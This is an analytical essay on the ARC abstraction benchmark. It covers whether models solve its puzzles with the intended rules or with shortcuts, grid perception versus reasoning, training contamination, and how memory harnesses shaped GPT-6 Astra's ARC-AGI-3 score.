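Adding even a few ARC specialists to a sample of general-purpose models could greatly weaken the correlation between ARC and other benchmarks. Suppose five general models score 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% on ARC, and each model's average on other benchmarks equals its ARC score. The correlation is 1. If we add two specialists that score 60% and 84% on ARC and zero on everything else, it falls to 0.46.

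Both figures are correct. The correlation of 1 is the one to use for predicting how another general model will do on ARC. The lower figure shows that a system can do well on ARC without the other abilities. Similarly, adding chess programs to a sample of people would weaken the correlation between chess and other mental skills, even though the correlation among the people would stay the same.

Specialist systems don't refute the finding that ARC scores rise with general capability among general-purpose models. But they suggest that this relationship depends on how developers currently train those models, and that it could weaken if some developers adopted the specialists' methods and others didn't. In CHARM, generated examples added about 16 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 19 on ARC-AGI-2. The effect on a large language model could be much smaller. But if it were similar, it would exceed the 15-point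 gap on ARC-AGI-2 between GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and people could easily mistake the effect of more practice for better reasoning.

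## What abilities do language models use when they solve ARC tasks?

A model that produces a correct grid may have found the rule the designers intended, or a different rule that happens to give the same answer. Models seem to find the intended rule most of the time, though they take shortcuts more often than people do. Their scores also depend heavily on how well they read grids and, in the interactive games, on how much they can remember.

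### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

The most direct evidence comes from *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, a study by Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues. Performance here means a score on a test, and competence the general ability the test is supposed to measure.

They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles in ARC's format that Mitchell and two other researchers published in 2023. It covers 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", with 30 puzzles for each. The puzzles present each concept in several ways, so someone who understands the concept should solve most of them.

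Beger and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 one attempt at each puzzle, and required both a grid and a rule in plain English. They presented the puzzles as numbers or as images, with or without letting the models run Python code, and varied how much reasoning o3 could do. They compared the models' answers and rules with those that people had given in the 2023 study after seeing the puzzles as images.

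The researchers then graded each rule by hand as the intended one, an unintended one that still fits all the demonstrations, or wrong. When four of them graded the same 192 rules separately, any two agreed about 85% of the time.

In one puzzle, the intended rule is to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the colours that appear least often, sort their code numbers, and return the second smallest. This rule fits the demonstrations and gives the right answer, but only because of how the colours happen to be numbered. In another puzzle, the solver must find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping ones. Claude picked the colour that filled the smallest share of the box around it, which works only if the bottom shape is the sparsest.

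The table shows the rules behind correct answers. The models received numbers, reasoned at medium effort and could use Python.

| Test-taker | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits | Wrong rule | Unclear or missing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
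| People (images) | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The human figure rises to 8.9% if we leave out the rules the researchers couldn't classify.

o3 got slightly more grids right than people did, but it got the grid right using the intended rule on only 55% of the puzzles. The figure for people is about 67%, assuming their unclassified rules were like their classified ones.

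### How much does the test grid filter out?

ARC guards against shortcuts by using a new test grid, on which a rule that fits the demonstrations by accident may fail. In the study, o3 got the test grid right about 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, and about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended rule that fit the demonstrations. So a little under half of the shortcuts fail on the test grid, and most of o3's accuracy on these puzzles reflects the intended concepts.

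More reasoning didn't clearly help o3 find those concepts. Raising its reasoning effort from low to medium, without Python, increased its accuracy from 68.3% to 77.1%, but only about 3.4 points of that 8.8-point gain came from correct grids with the intended rule. One possible explanation is that a model that keeps searching eventually finds some complicated rule that fits, though these are single runs and the difference amounts to a few dozen puzzles.

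The stated rules are imperfect evidence of how the models reached their answers. In the text condition, the rules matched the submitted grid in at least 92% of cases for each model, but a model could find the grid and then make up a rule to match. A model's approach also varies between attempts. When Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 of the puzzles, the rules got the same grade in all three runs only slightly more than half the time.

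The comparison with people is also imperfect, because people saw coloured pictures while the models in the table saw numbers. Sorting colours by number is a natural mistake for someone who sees only numbers. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people would take the same shortcuts if they worked from numbers. They also didn't grade rules from any model newer than these three, so the shares could be quite different for the best models of 2026.

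### Numbers and pictures

When the models saw images, as people had, their scores collapsed.

| Model, medium effort | Numbers | Numbers, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |

But the models often gave the right rule for puzzles they failed. With images and Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but got only 29.2% of the grids right. Gemini stated it for 23.5% and got 5.8% right. Typically a model got the grid's size wrong, put an object slightly in the wrong place or mixed up the colour codes. Python helped o3 by letting it measure the picture with image-processing software.

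So a grid score can overstate a model's ability to abstract when the task is presented as numbers, because the model can get the grid right by using a shortcut. It can understate that ability when the task is presented as images, because the model can find the rule and still get the grid wrong.

Some failures have even less to do with abstraction. Claude's score on the number version, without Python, rises from 60.2% to 72.5% if the researchers also accept correct grids in the wrong format, such as with commas between the rows. The models also did badly at reproducing large grids. On puzzles about cleaning up noise, o3 solved 46.7%, compared with 89% for people. On counting puzzles, where the answer is often a single short row, o3 solved 80%, compared with 61% for people.

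### Do models fail because they can't read the grid?

Some researchers think that models failed ARC tasks mainly because they struggled with perception (picking out the objects in a grid) rather than reasoning (finding the rule that connects them).

Almost all ARC testing presents the grid to the model as text, row by row. In a grid 20 cells wide, a cell and the one directly below it are 20 numbers apart, so a vertical line that a person sees at a glance becomes a series of widely separated digits. *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2023) found that GPT-4 solved only 13 of 50 very easy ARC tasks, and attributed the poor results to this layout. GPT-4 did much better when the researchers gave it a list of the objects in each grid. It also did better on puzzles that fit on a single line, but was still far from perfect, so layout wasn't its only problem.

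*LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI* (Mikel Bober-Irizar, writing as anokas, December 2024) sorted ARC-AGI-1 tasks by the total number of cells in their demonstrations. Models before o3 did well on the smallest tasks but badly on those with more than about 512 cells. o3 handled tasks with up to perhaps 4,096 cells. Task size made no difference to how well people did.

Most of the tasks have around 1,000 cells, so a model that becomes able to handle grids of that size will suddenly solve many more of them. Bober-Irizar concluded that ARC had probably understated the reasoning of earlier models and overstated o3's improvement. This supports the view that models improved steadily but their ARC scores jumped when they passed a threshold.

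Larger tasks could also have harder rules, so he tested size directly. He first reran 57 tasks that o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, had solved before, and it solved 39 of them (68%) again. He then doubled every row and column in those 39 tasks, which kept the rule practically the same, but o1-mini solved only 8 of the enlarged versions. Luck can't explain a fall that large, because a 68% success rate would give about 27 out of 39.

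This is good evidence that grid size itself hurt the older models, but it doesn't show that they failed to perceive the objects, because they may just have made copying errors. For example, a model that gets each cell right 99.8% of the time would complete 67% of 200-cell grids without a mistake, but only 20% of 800-cell grids.

### An experiment that separates seeing from reasoning

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tried to separate perceiving the pictures from working out the rule. A model first described each picture in words without seeing the others, so it couldn't compare them and start working out the rule. A model then received the original puzzle with all the descriptions and had to solve it.

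Models did significantly better when they described the puzzle first and then solved it than when they did both in one go. A weak model that received descriptions from a strong one did almost as well as the strong model working alone. The researchers read through the models' reasoning and attributed about 80% of the failures to perception.

The 80% figure is probably too high for ARC. Wang and colleagues counted each failure under the first step that went wrong. Perception comes first, so misreading the picture counts as a perception failure even if the model would also have missed the rule. Wang and colleagues also used three similar collections of puzzles instead of ARC, and gave the models pictures. Official ARC scores come from text, which the models in Beger and colleagues' study handled far better. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) also found that replacing the numbers with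 pictures lowered scores on ARC. Older models could hardly read the pictures. *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency* reports that when GPT-4o was asked to convert small ARC grids from images into numbers, it got the dimensions right about half the time and never got a whole grid right.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) similarly argues that models run out of moves in ARC-AGI-3 games mostly because they misread the scene, rather than because they plan badly. The researchers compared nine ways of presenting the opening screens of two games. The model scored 3 out of 28 for understanding the scene in the original format, which used about 3,500 tokens of text per screen, and 15 in a format that used 240. Two opening screens are weak evidence about a whole benchmark, but they show that the format matters a lot.

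### Is perception a distraction or part of the test?

Defenders of ARC can reply that seeing a group of cells as an object is already a form of abstraction. Solving the cleaning-up puzzles mostly consists of deciding which cells belong to a shape and which are noise. Bober-Irizar himself asks whether the trouble with large grids is a defect of the benchmark or of language models, since a general system should cope with an awkward format.

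That reply is fair if the question is how capable the model is. But Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns when it starts with the same basic knowledge as everyone else, and the notion of an object is first on his list of such knowledge. If language models lacked it, at least for grids written as text, their low scores reflected missing knowledge as well as slow learning, and comparing them with people was unfair by Chollet's own rules.

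The perception explanation also helps account for ARC's separation from other benchmarks before late 2024. Coding and mathematics tests don't require a model to find a vertical line in a list of digits. Difficulty with this would lower only ARC scores, so it would look like a separate ability in a factor analysis even though it has little to do with intelligence.

### Is visual pattern reasoning too narrow?

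In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Konstantine Arkoudas and Serafim Batzoglou raise an objection to ARC that would apply even if models read the grids perfectly. They distinguish perceptual abstraction, such as recognising that two different shapes are both triangles, from conceptual abstraction, such as recognising that a thermometer, a clock and a yardstick are all measuring instruments even though nothing in their appearance groups them. ARC's rules, such as rotating a shape or continuing a pattern, fall between the two but closer to the perceptual kind. Science and mathematics rely mostly on the conceptual kind, which Arkoudas and Batzoglou think depends on language.

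They also think leaving out language may be unfair to language models. Psychologists developed nonverbal tests for people who would be at a disadvantage on verbal ones, such as US Army recruits in the First World War who couldn't read or didn't speak English. By the same logic, it is unfair to give a visual test to someone with poor sight. People's visual systems evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while language models are much better with words than with images.

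In its *ARC-AGI Series*, ARC Prize defends leaving language out of the benchmark on the grounds that a test in English would reward cultural knowledge and disadvantage both people who don't know English and AI systems without extensive training on text. Arkoudas and Batzoglou answer that the capacity for language is common to practically all people and isn't learned knowledge. But a test has to use some particular language, and if a model was trained on much of the internet, its training data may include something similar to almost any question in that language. Leaving language out makes it easier to tell reasoning from memory, though it also leaves a lot of reasoning untested.

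The charge that ARC is unfair to language models is also much weaker now that they solve around 95% of the tasks in ARC-AGI-2. Language may even be helping them. Arkoudas and Batzoglou point out that many of the best ARC systems turn the puzzle into Python code, and that the underlying models have seen enormous amounts of Python. That gives them knowledge that the test was supposed to exclude.

The objection that ARC is narrow still applies when systems score highly. If anything, it matters more, because people now cite those scores as evidence of general reasoning. Vahdati and colleagues offer a partial reply, which is that methods developed for ARC, such as adapting a model during the test, have also worked on formal reasoning problems. This shows that the methods are general, but using them on grids doesn't make a system good at anything else.

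Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) argue that the first two versions of ARC mostly test near analogies, in which the examples resemble each other in colour, shape or number. In *ARCANA*, they present 200 puzzles that use the same kind of grid but require analogies with the real world. In one puzzle, teal cells represent ice, red cells hot water and blue cells cold water. Ice melts only where it touches hot water, and the number of cells stays the same. They report that undergraduates solved the puzzles reliably and that models did worse. However, only one person in six solved the most abstract puzzle, which represents a law of planetary motion.

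This supports the view that ARC covers only part of abstraction. But ARCANA covers more of it by relying on the solver's knowledge of ice, gears and candles, the kind of learned knowledge Chollet wanted to keep out. It may be impossible to test conceptual abstraction without assuming some learned concepts.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou's alternative, ProofGrid, avoids both grids and everyday knowledge. Models write, check and repair proofs in a very simple formal language. Arkoudas and Batzoglou have run it on 24 models, so it would be useful to compare those scores with the same models' ARC scores. If ARC measures reasoning about new problems in general, its scores should predict proof-writing better than a model's general capability does.

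### How new are the tasks to the models?

General-purpose models have trained on some ARC puzzles. The early version of o3 had trained on about 300 of the public ones, which Chollet published for that purpose. Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code without being told it, so it had probably trained on a fair number too. Neither fact shows how much the training helped.

Beger and colleagues tried to find out by replacing each digit in the public evaluation tasks with a symbol, such as "?" for 1 and "@" for 3. This doesn't change the puzzles, because the digits are only labels for colours. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 twice on each version at medium effort.

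| Public evaluation tasks | With digits | With symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

On average, the score fell by 14 points on ARC-AGI-1 and by 8 on ARC-AGI-2. Beger and colleagues suggest that training on ARC tasks had overfitted GPT-5.2 to ARC's usual number code, and that its normal score therefore overstates how well it handles new problems.

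That is plausible, but models also see far more tables of digits than of punctuation marks in the rest of their training, so symbols could be harder even for a model that had never seen ARC. A better test would keep the digits but shuffle which color each one stands for, so that 3 no longer means green. The puzzles would still use familiar numbers, so only habits specific to ARC would stop working.

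The result also shows that familiarity with the digit encoding can explain only part of GPT-5.2's score. When symbols replaced the digits, the model kept about four fifths of its score on ARC-AGI-1 and about two thirds on ARC-AGI-2. A model that had only memorised puzzles as strings of digits would have lost nearly all of its score.

The tasks in the first two versions of ARC are now only partly new to language models. Unless the hidden puzzles have leaked, a model hasn't seen them, but it knows the format, the colour code and probably many of the common rules, whereas a typical human test-taker learns the format from a short tutorial. A high score shows that the model can solve unseen puzzles of a familiar type. This ability goes beyond memorisation, but Chollet wanted tasks that neither the system nor its developers could have prepared for.

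When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, it came closer to testing models on tasks they hadn't been prepared for. By September, developers had had more than five months to study the public games and build similar ones. Outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement in scores since launch came from such preparation and how much from better models. One way to find out would be to test a fully trained model on the next version of ARC the day that version is released.

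### Does the score belong to the model?

Researchers can learn more from the games than from a finished grid, because they can read a model's reasoning next to each move. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* did this for 160 replays of two models that scored below 0.5%. When GPT-6 Astra did far better in September 2026, ARC Prize reported that it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. In one game, it recorded the direction of a hub, the lengths of several moving parts, and what each control did.

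This is fairly direct evidence that Astra works out how a game behaves, which is what the test is meant to measure. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) welcomes this evidence, having argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world. But he says the key question is how robust this ability is, and that nobody outside OpenAI knows much about how the system works.

Astra's score depended heavily on its memory. It scored 62.7% under the Standard harness, where it had only its own notes, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations. The run with the adapter also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that even with its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points higher than its best score under the Standard harness.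 On tasks it solved under both harnesses, Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter, presumably because it didn't have to relearn what it had already worked out.

So Astra was limited under the Standard harness mostly by a lack of memory rather than by an inability to understand the games. A Standard score partly measures how well a model selects what to write down.

The adapter only preserves the model's earlier inputs and reasoning, unlike the specialised harnesses that researchers built around particular games, so Chollet's objection to benchmark-specific harnesses doesn't apply to it. According to The Decoder, Chollet concedes that letting companies use different settings makes their scores harder to compare, but he accepts this if they report the settings and the cost.

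TNW's headline goes too far, because OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did much worse with similar memory features.

| Model | Standard harness | With OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Changing the harness adds 31 points to Sol's score and 37 to Astra's. Switching from Sol to Astra adds 55 points under the Standard harness and 62 with the memory features. The comparison is rough, because Astra couldn't score much higher than 99.9%, and Sol's 38.3% may come from a different set of games. (OpenAI says the two settings tripled Sol's score, but 38.3% is nearly five times 7.8%.) Still, the model seems to matter more than the harness. The widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% combines the two effects.

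The Standard harness score is better for comparing models from different companies, since they all play under the same conditions. The adapter score is probably fairer for comparing Astra with people, because human players could remember the whole game and didn't have to rely on notes. The 99.9% reflects both the model and its memory, much as a person's score reflects both their reasoning and their memory.
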